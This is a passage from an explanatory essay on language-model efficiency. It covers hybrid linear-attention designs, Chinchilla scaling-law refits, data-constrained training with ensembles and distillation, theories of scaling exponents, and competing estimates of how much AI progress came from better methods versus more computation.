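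The hybrid did better on most of these tests, which is surprising because its memory is smaller. But a version with the older updating rule averaged 51.2 on the long-text tests, slightly worse than full attention. Both models scored under 30 on MRCR, so keeping a long text in memory doesn't guarantee that a model can use it well.

At a million tokens, Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds to write each token, compared with 11.48 for full attention. Most of this sixfold speedup came from using the saved memory to process more texts at once. With a single text, it was 2.2 times as fast. The design saves much less in training. In separate runs at a length of 4,096 tokens, it reached the same loss as full attention with about 14% less computation.

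Zhang and colleagues chose the three-to-one ratio by training small models with different mixes. The table shows the models' perplexity (lower is better) on text they hadn't trained on.

| Linear layers for each full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The differences are small. These models were also trained on texts of only 4,096 tokens, so the best ratio for texts of a million tokens could be quite different.

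Developers have since used hybrids in much larger models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has 104 billion active parameters, has 69 linear layers and 24 with full attention, according to its model card. Ring-2.5-1T uses seven linear layers for each full one. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), its cache is about 36 times smaller than it would be with grouped-query attention, with a factor of 4.5 from latent attention and about 8 from the hybrid design. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 are also hybrids, although Gemma 4 replaces the linear layers with ones that attend only to a window of recent tokens. In all these models, the remaining full-attention layers still account for the memory and computation that long texts require, as *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes. A three-to-one hybrid reduces these requirements to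 about a quarter, but they still grow with text length at the same rate as before.

### Subquadratic's claims

The company Subquadratic says it has removed this growth without giving up recall. In May 2026 it launched SubQ, a model with an advertised limit of 12 million tokens (Harvey, 2026, *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks*). SubQ selects tokens by their content, as DeepSeek's models do, but the company says the total computation its attention requires rises only in proportion to the length of the text.

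Subquadratic's *SubQ 1.1 Small Technical Report* gives a 64.5-fold reduction in attention computation at a million tokens, and a 56-fold speedup on a single attention layer. Both figures compare SubQ with full attention, which the newest DeepSeek and Moonshot models have largely replaced. They also exclude the rest of the network, so the overall saving is smaller. In a model shaped like Chinchilla, a 64.5-fold cut in attention computation would reduce the total computation for reading a million tokens about ninefold.

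The evidence on recall is weaker than the advertising suggests. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* reports a score of 83 for a research model on MRCR v2, a test of finding and combining several pieces of information in a long text. The model available to customers scored 65.9 in a test that the company says a third party verified. The company lists scores of 74 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 32.2 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 26.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the verified score holds up, SubQ is a competitive long-text model at up to a million tokens. The claim about 12 million tokens rests on the company's own research model.

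## Does making models larger make them more efficient?

Developers can also make a model larger without changing its design. A larger model is more efficient in that it learns more from each token and recalls rarer facts. But it needs more computation for every answer, and each further drop in loss takes far more computation than the last. When text is scarce, averaging several models reduces the amount of text needed by more than enlarging a single model does.

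### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up the training runs behind Chinchilla in a formula:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited training text. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

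The original coefficients were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart and refitted the formula for the research group Epoch AI. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that rounding had made the published numbers worse. The original formula implies a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used.

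| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Only the last two terms can shrink. Halving the second takes about 7.7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)), and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text (2^(1/0.28)). Training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computation.

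| | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP to train | FLOP per token to run | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.94 |
| Both terms halved | 540 billion | 17 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.81 |
| Both halved again | 4.1 trillion | 200 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 8.3 × 10¹² | 1.75 |

The first 90-fold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06. Training the last model would also take six times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

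The refit is more encouraging, because its exponents imply that each halving takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the text, or about 49 times the computation. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs that Hoffmann and colleagues had done on a different collection of web text. It got 0.353 for both exponents, which implies a factor of 51. All these numbers become less reliable far beyond the scale of the original runs. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and used it to predict larger ones, the predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened.

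### What a larger model gains

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models need less text to reach a given loss. The table shows how much less, using the refitted formula to calculate what a dense model would need to reach a loss of 2.1.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | FLOP to train | FLOP per token to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 620 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
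| 70 billion | 95 billion | 4.0 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 700 billion | 55 billion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Unlimited | 37 billion | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters saves 85% of the text, and going from 70 to 700 billion saves only another 42%. However large the model, it still needs 37 billion tokens, because size does nothing to the data term. Meanwhile, the computation for each token of an answer rises tenfold with every row. (The largest models in the original runs had about 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows are extrapolations.)

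A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of this computation when it runs. It can still store the rarer facts that come with greater total size, as Li's test showed.

The amount of training text matters as well as the model's size. Chinchilla is much smaller than Gopher but was trained on more text, and it recalled more facts. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, with 64 worked examples and no documents to consult. Chinchilla got 35.5% right and Gopher 28.2%.

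### When text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that developers can always get more text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out that training computation has been growing about fourfold a year, while web text has been growing about 3% a year. They asked how good a model can get if its developer has unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of text.

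The usual approach is to train a larger model and go through the text several times, but eventually the model overfits: it memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. In these experiments, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the lowest loss was 3.75.

Kim and colleagues got much better results by strengthening weight decay, which discourages memorization. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual value. With this change, loss kept falling as models grew, and the fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43.

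Kim and colleagues did better still with ensembles, averaging the predictions of several models trained on the same text from different random starts. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the text, and different models learn different ones. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size is 3.17.

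Kim and colleagues expressed this as a saving in data by calculating how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives the standard method's loss as 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23, where D is the number of tokens in billions. By this formula, the loss is 3.77 at 200 million tokens and 3.17 at about 1.07 billion, which is just over five times as much text.

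Other researchers have since reported larger savings. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed for ensembles by saving many snapshots from one training run. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate so that the model moves away from one good set of weights and settles on another. They also train each new snapshot partly on the predictions of the one before.

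| Source | Text | Method | Data saved, as a factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | One model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.1 | Trained model |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Five such models | 3.75 | Trained models |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.2 | Extrapolation |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | Snapshots of models with 1.8 billion parameters | 12.9 | Trained models, different baseline |
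| Kim and colleagues | 4 billion tokens of mathematics | Eight copies of Llama 3.2 3B, trained further | 17.5 | Trained models |

The last two figures overstate how much the methods help. On Mandal and colleagues' scale, an ordinary ensemble of eight models already saves a factor of 10, so most of the 12.9 doesn't come from their new method. In the mathematics experiment, the ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained on 73 billion, but the single model used the original developers' settings. With 4 billion training tokens, better settings alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the ensemble raised it further to 40.6%.

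These methods learn from less text by using far more computation. If each of Kim and colleagues' five large models went through the text 16 times, as their rule for ensembles suggests, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times what a model with the Chinchilla ratio would use on 200 million tokens. Generating answers also takes more computation. Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble from 256 passes through the text has 128 snapshots, so it needs as much computation per token as a dense model with 230 billion parameters, although 16 snapshots do nearly as well.

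Distillation removes most of the extra computation per answer. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of its parameters.

### Would this work for the largest models?

Early methods for training on repeated text could produce worse models when given more computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula and found that strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%. But Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, showed that with 100 million tokens, this recipe would work best at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and give worse results beyond that. The recipe used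 the same weight decay for every model, but larger models and more passes over the data need more. When Baron and colleagues adjusted weight decay and added ensembles, loss fell from 3.35 to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and to just under 3.20 at 10²⁰.

They also estimate that a second model becomes worth training once the budget exceeds about 14,000 × D^1.9 FLOP, where D is the size of the dataset in tokens. For 100 million tokens, this threshold is 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, it would be about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or some 70,000 times the compute DeepSeek used. They fitted this rule on at most 400 million tokens, so the figure for V4-Pro is only a rough indication. Still, it suggests that ensembles are more useful today for scarce material, such as good mathematics, than for general web text.

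Researchers disagree about whether the savings would last at larger scales. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect a roughly constant saving beyond that. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeated text helps larger models less. By their formula, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter can gain as much from endless repetition as from adding fresh text four times the size of the original. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the maximum gain is equivalent to adding about 0.6 times the original amount. Qin and colleagues trained models with up to 600 million parameters and didn't study ensembles, so both findings could be right.

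The BabyLM challenge tests how well models learn from about as much text as a child is exposed to. Entrants may use up to 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the track, and go through them ten times, with no limit on computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The most successful entries learn to fill in hidden words as well as predict the next word. GPT-BERT, which won both tracks in 2024 according to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025), does this. So does the 2025 winner on language tasks with 10 million words, which changes how it chooses words to hide as training goes on. Filling in a word lets the model use the text on both sides, which may help it learn more from each sentence.

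The challenge ranks entries by test scores, so we can't easily tell from its results how much data they saved. But even with a 13-fold saving, the Pythia models discussed earlier would have needed more than a hundred times as many words as a 13-year-old to reach their modest grammar scores.

### Why does loss follow a power law?

A new design could improve on these trends by lowering the constant A or raising the exponent. Lowering A, for example by needing half as many parameters for any given loss, saves the same proportion of parameters at every scale. Raising the exponent saves a larger proportion as models grow. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.34, each halving of the model term would take 4 times as many parameters instead of 7.7. Researchers have several explanations for the exponent, which differ on how easily a new design could change it.

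Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge and skill, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the frequency of the nth skill is proportional to 1/n^1.34, then once the model has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is the total frequency of the rest, which falls as 1/n^0.34. If every skill takes about the same number of parameters, this gives the exponent for parameters in the Chinchilla formula. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found a similar pattern in the frequency of board positions in games, so the explanation may not be specific to language.

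If this is right, the exponent for model size depends on the text, and a design that stores each skill in fewer parameters would change only the constant. But the exponent for training time could change. In Michaud and colleagues' model, a skill that comes up a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn. With the frequencies above, loss falls with the number of training steps to the power 0.25. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this with a "Domino" model, in which skills follow one another at a steady pace and the exponent is 0.34. Halving the loss takes 7.7 times as many steps in the Domino model, compared with about 15 times as many in Michaud and colleagues' model. A learner that didn't have to wait for so many examples of each rare skill could therefore improve much faster with scale.

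*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the exponent by how networks represent features, such as whether a word is plural. Each feature has its own direction in the lists of numbers that pass through the network. There are far more features than numbers in each list (the network's width), so the directions overlap and interfere with one another. If a network represents all its features this way, the interference shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and so does the loss. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in four families of open models.

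A transformer's parameter count, N, grows in proportion to its number of layers times the square of its width. If developers increase depth and width together, N grows with the cube of width, and loss should fall as 1/N^(1/3), close to the measured exponent. On this account, training on different text would barely change the exponent, but a way to widen the network with fewer added parameters might. For example, if N grew only with the square of width, the exponent would be one half.

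Another explanation is based on the geometry of the data. Suppose texts vary along d dimensions, and a network predicts well only near cases it has learned. To halve the distance between neighboring cases, it has to learn 2^d times as many. If its error falls with the square of that distance, the exponent is 2/d, so an exponent of 0.34 would mean about six dimensions. A design with the right assumptions about language built in might have fewer dimensions to cover, which would raise the exponent.

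The experiments so far mostly show changes in the constant. The curves for Kim and colleagues' three methods have data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, even though the methods differ a lot in how much text they need. But all three use similar transformers, so this is weak evidence about very different designs. I don't think any of these theories rules out a better exponent.

### Will small developers catch up?

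*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the argument, mentioned earlier, that diminishing returns will erase most of the advantage of spending more. The paper comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies progress in computing. It compares a leading company, whose spending grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The leader's loss falls faster at first, but its gains shrink as the loss approaches the minimum possible, and the meek developer slowly catches up.

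We can illustrate this with made-up growth rates. Suppose that chips and methods together make each dollar three times as effective every year, and that the leader also quadruples its spending each year while its rival's stays constant. Both start with Chinchilla's loss, which is about 0.25 above the minimum, and halving that excess takes 90 times the computation. The gap between them grows to 0.07 after four years, then falls to 0.04 after ten, when the leader is spending a million times as much as its rival, and to 0.01 after twenty.

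But a small difference in loss can go with a large difference in ability. Chinchilla's loss is only 0.03 to 0.06 below Gopher's by the Chinchilla formula, depending on the coefficients, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Other changes in training may explain some of that gain. Even so, a gap of 0.04 in loss after ten years could matter a lot to users.

The MIT group has since qualified its argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. The leader can stay ahead forever on a measure without a limit. Whether small developers catch up therefore depends on which measure matters to users.

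They give the example of two software engineers. One checks a model's work every few hours and wants the model to make fewer mistakes between checks. The other wants to give the model the longest possible task. Suppose each task consists of independent steps, and a single mistake ruins the whole task.

| Chance of error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
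|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 95.1% | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |

Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% raises the first engineer's success rate by less than nine percentage points, but it lets the second hand over tasks ten times as long. Similarly, chess engines keep getting stronger against one another, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people has no reason to pay for anything stronger.

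Recent progress doesn't seem to be approaching a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2025), who combined many benchmarks into a single scale and found that capability rises by about the same amount each time computation is multiplied by a given factor. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that its Capabilities Index, which uses this approach, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On a scale like this, a developer whose computation grows faster than its rivals' keeps pulling ahead. But Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open models have often matched the leaders' abilities within a year.

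The length of tasks that models can complete has grown too fast for larger training runs alone to explain. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate, which doubles the length of task a model can complete, takes about 90 times as much training computation. If training computation grows fourfold a year, each doubling would take more than three years. But METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

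Better methods, more computation per answer and training on the tasks themselves could all have contributed to the difference. Small developers benefit from better methods only if they can copy them. Fogelson and colleagues assume that improvements spread to everyone, but acknowledge that a leading company could slow its rivals by keeping its improvements secret.

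## How much past progress came from better methods, and how much from scale?

Models have improved faster than larger training runs alone can explain, so better methods must have contributed a good deal. Researchers' estimates of that contribution range from a 1.6-fold to a 60-fold saving in training computation each year, partly because they measure different things. The transformer makes the effects of methods and scale harder to separate, because it saves more computation in larger training runs. Part of what looks like steady progress in methods therefore came from using one design at a growing scale.

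### Measuring methods in computation

Suppose an older method takes 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train a model to a certain loss, and a newer method reaches the same loss with 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. But the gain may be different for a larger run. If the older method needs 8 × 10²³ FLOP to reach some lower loss and the newer one needs 4 × 10²², the gain is 20. A single number describes an improvement properly only if the gain is the same at every scale.

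The usual starting point is an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token of training text counts for more in later years. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every eight to nine months, a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

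Training computation grew about ten-million-fold in roughly the same period. Better methods would therefore account for 4.3 of the 11.3 powers of ten in combined progress, or a bit over a third. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to computation and the rest to methods.

These figures are quite uncertain. The published version's 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months. The researchers also had to infer the gain from models that different people built for different purposes, because nobody had trained a 2012 design with 2023's computation.

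### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gain. They work at MIT FutureTech, the group that argued small developers will catch up. They replaced one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

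| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting weights, instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position, instead of the original encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a different function in the feed-forward step | 1.17 |
| A simpler kind of rescaling | 1.09 |
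| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and their combined effect is less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four components changed back to roughly their 2017 versions. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They made the same comparison with the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product of the separate gains is 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

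One likely reason is that a model's components suit one another. An old component may do more harm in a modern model than it did in its original model, so replacing it with the newer component in a modern model would make the newer one look more valuable than it was.

Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for changes they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor for small models was only about 76. The 2024 estimate of 22,000 is 290 times as large.

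### An advantage that grows with scale

Most of this gap disappears if the gains grow with the size of the training run. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar sizes, on the same web text. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

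They fitted a power law to each design's loss, after subtracting 1.9 for the part of the loss no model can remove. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation more than doubles its advantage over the LSTM. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the changes since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of computation at any scale.

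The Chinchilla correction also matters more in larger runs. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the computation would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule increases both by about the same factor. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, about what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the factor would be more than 40. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers took until 2022 to correct the mistake partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

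The table shows how Gundlach and colleagues divide the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the scale of notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, they calculate each share from logarithms, which amounts to counting doublings.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
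| Mixture-of-experts models and smaller changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total. The 2024 estimate is 6.5 times as large as this total, and better training text, other inventions or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

Gundlach and colleagues call a change scale-dependent if its gain varies with the amount of computation. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was a factor of about 77. By 2023 it was 352, even with Kaplan's proportions, and the increase came entirely from larger runs. The 352-fold gain therefore can't be fully separated into a part due to scale and a part due to architecture, because LSTMs would have gained much less from the extra computation.

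For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new methods improved efficiency by a factor of about 20. Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would give a factor of 32 over ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper. In that comparison, efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in computation, but only every 13 months with computation held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at constant computation came from the switch to transformers.

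The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. Forethought cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The MIT calculation used a constant factor of 2. The two estimates differ widely, but in both, the gain grows with computation. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run, while Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

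### Progress compared with what?

If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which older design we compare against. If a developer trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more computation every year but never improved its methods, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over a dense transformer would stay at a factor of 2, if that factor is constant.

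| Year | Gain over an LSTM (illustration) | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 2,657 | 2 |

Someone who uses the LSTM as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress, even though the developer has invented nothing. A forecaster who extrapolates that trend and then adds expected growth in computation may count some of computation's benefit twice.

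### How far can we trust the MIT result?

The main weakness is how far the estimate extrapolates. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the result for 2023 is for a run more than 100,000 times as large. A small error in the exponents makes a large difference over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is firmer than the figure of 3,360.

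The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but that may not hold for models thousands of times larger. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But all the models were trained on stretches of just 128 tokens, and longer texts would probably favor the transformer because the LSTM's summary of earlier text has a fixed size.

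The calculation for the Chinchilla correction assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models nobody knows whether they did. The experiments also leave out better training text, which is a serious omission, and everything developers do after the main training run.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, thinks the result is substantial but not conclusive evidence for scale dependence. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Epoch AI published in February 2026, he notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that improvement, and he thinks better training data probably can.

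### Whitfill's correction

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a different problem with the 2024 estimate. The fitted formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. In reality, some have better methods than others, and this may affect how much text they use.

If developers with better methods use less text because they can compete without more, using more text will seem to help very little in the published results. The formula will then attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time, and the estimate of progress will be too high. The estimate will be too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most text.

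Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. When researchers keep methods fixed and vary only the amount of text, they find an exponent of about 0.37, while the 2024 study's fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the 2024 study overstated the rate about ninefold. If so, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the gain would be about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold.

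A gain of 3 is hard to believe, because the MIT group measured 7.9 even in tiny models. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. He also simulated the bias, using the dates and amounts of text from the 2024 study. With a true rate of progress of 45% a year and a moderate correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of text, the method's estimates ranged from 16.5% to 93%. He considers the exact numbers unreliable, but they show that the bias can be large in either direction.

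### How much came from better text?

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better training data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, though he saw signs that new designs had begun to matter more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is much larger, and a trained classifier has filtered it for usefulness. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text.

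Patel and Han couldn't compare losses across different texts, so they used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching to the newer text was worth a 12.0-fold increase in computation, and switching to the newer recipe was worth a 3.7-fold increase. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains therefore seem to overlap when expressed as savings in computation, even though Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement contribute fairly independently to test scores.

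The result may not apply to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from careful selection, but a large one can learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers must repeat it more often. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but hurt once there was enough computation. The tests also consist of questions in ordinary English prose. One broad collection, which includes legal opinions, patents and program code, did worse on them than the Reddit links, but programming tests might have ranked the collections differently.

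Patel and Han also caution against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible, for instance by preventing sudden failures or reducing memory use, and small experiments don't measure that benefit.

### How fast are methods improving now?

The estimates in the table are all yearly reductions in the training computation needed for a given level of performance.

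| Source | What it covers | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy tests, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inventions they could account for, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of published models, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many benchmarks | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's guess for all training, February 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
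| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The single scale of capability mentioned earlier is theirs, and it covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. To estimate progress in methods, they first used 12 of Meta's Llama models to work out how much capability more computation adds. They then measured how much capability had risen beyond what added computation would explain.

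A made-up example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose ten times as much computation raises capability by 0.5 units, and a year of better methods raises it by 0.4. The better methods then have the same effect as multiplying computation by 10^(0.4/0.5), or about 6. If ten times as much computation raises capability by only 0.25 units, the same improvement in methods is equivalent to multiplying computation by about 40. So the answer depends heavily on how much capability rises with computation, which the researchers estimated from a dozen models.

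The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. The figures are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed for a capability falls after some developer first reaches it. The team took a series of scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks. For each score, they found each model that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line through these models. The median of the lines gives a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

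Individual lines range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold reduction. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an exceptional amount of computation. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by outside estimates reached the same level with far less, but nobody improved methods tenfold in that week. On the forum LessWrong, one critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. MIRI's researcher removed both and still got reductions of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that claim. The critic's forecast for the year to September 2026 was a reduction of about 13-fold, and the MIRI post's was about 20-fold, so by then they disagreed much less about catch-up progress than it might seem from their argument.

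Developers who are catching up can train on an existing model's outputs, an advantage that the first developer to reach a capability lacks. DistilBERT, an early example of this method, called distillation, kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. That is a more than 30-fold gain in training efficiency, but it was possible only because BERT had already been trained.

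Developers may also have trained newer models more specifically for the benchmarks, and many newer models write out long chains of thought, which moves some of the computation from training to use. The MIRI post compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth as much training computation, but cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

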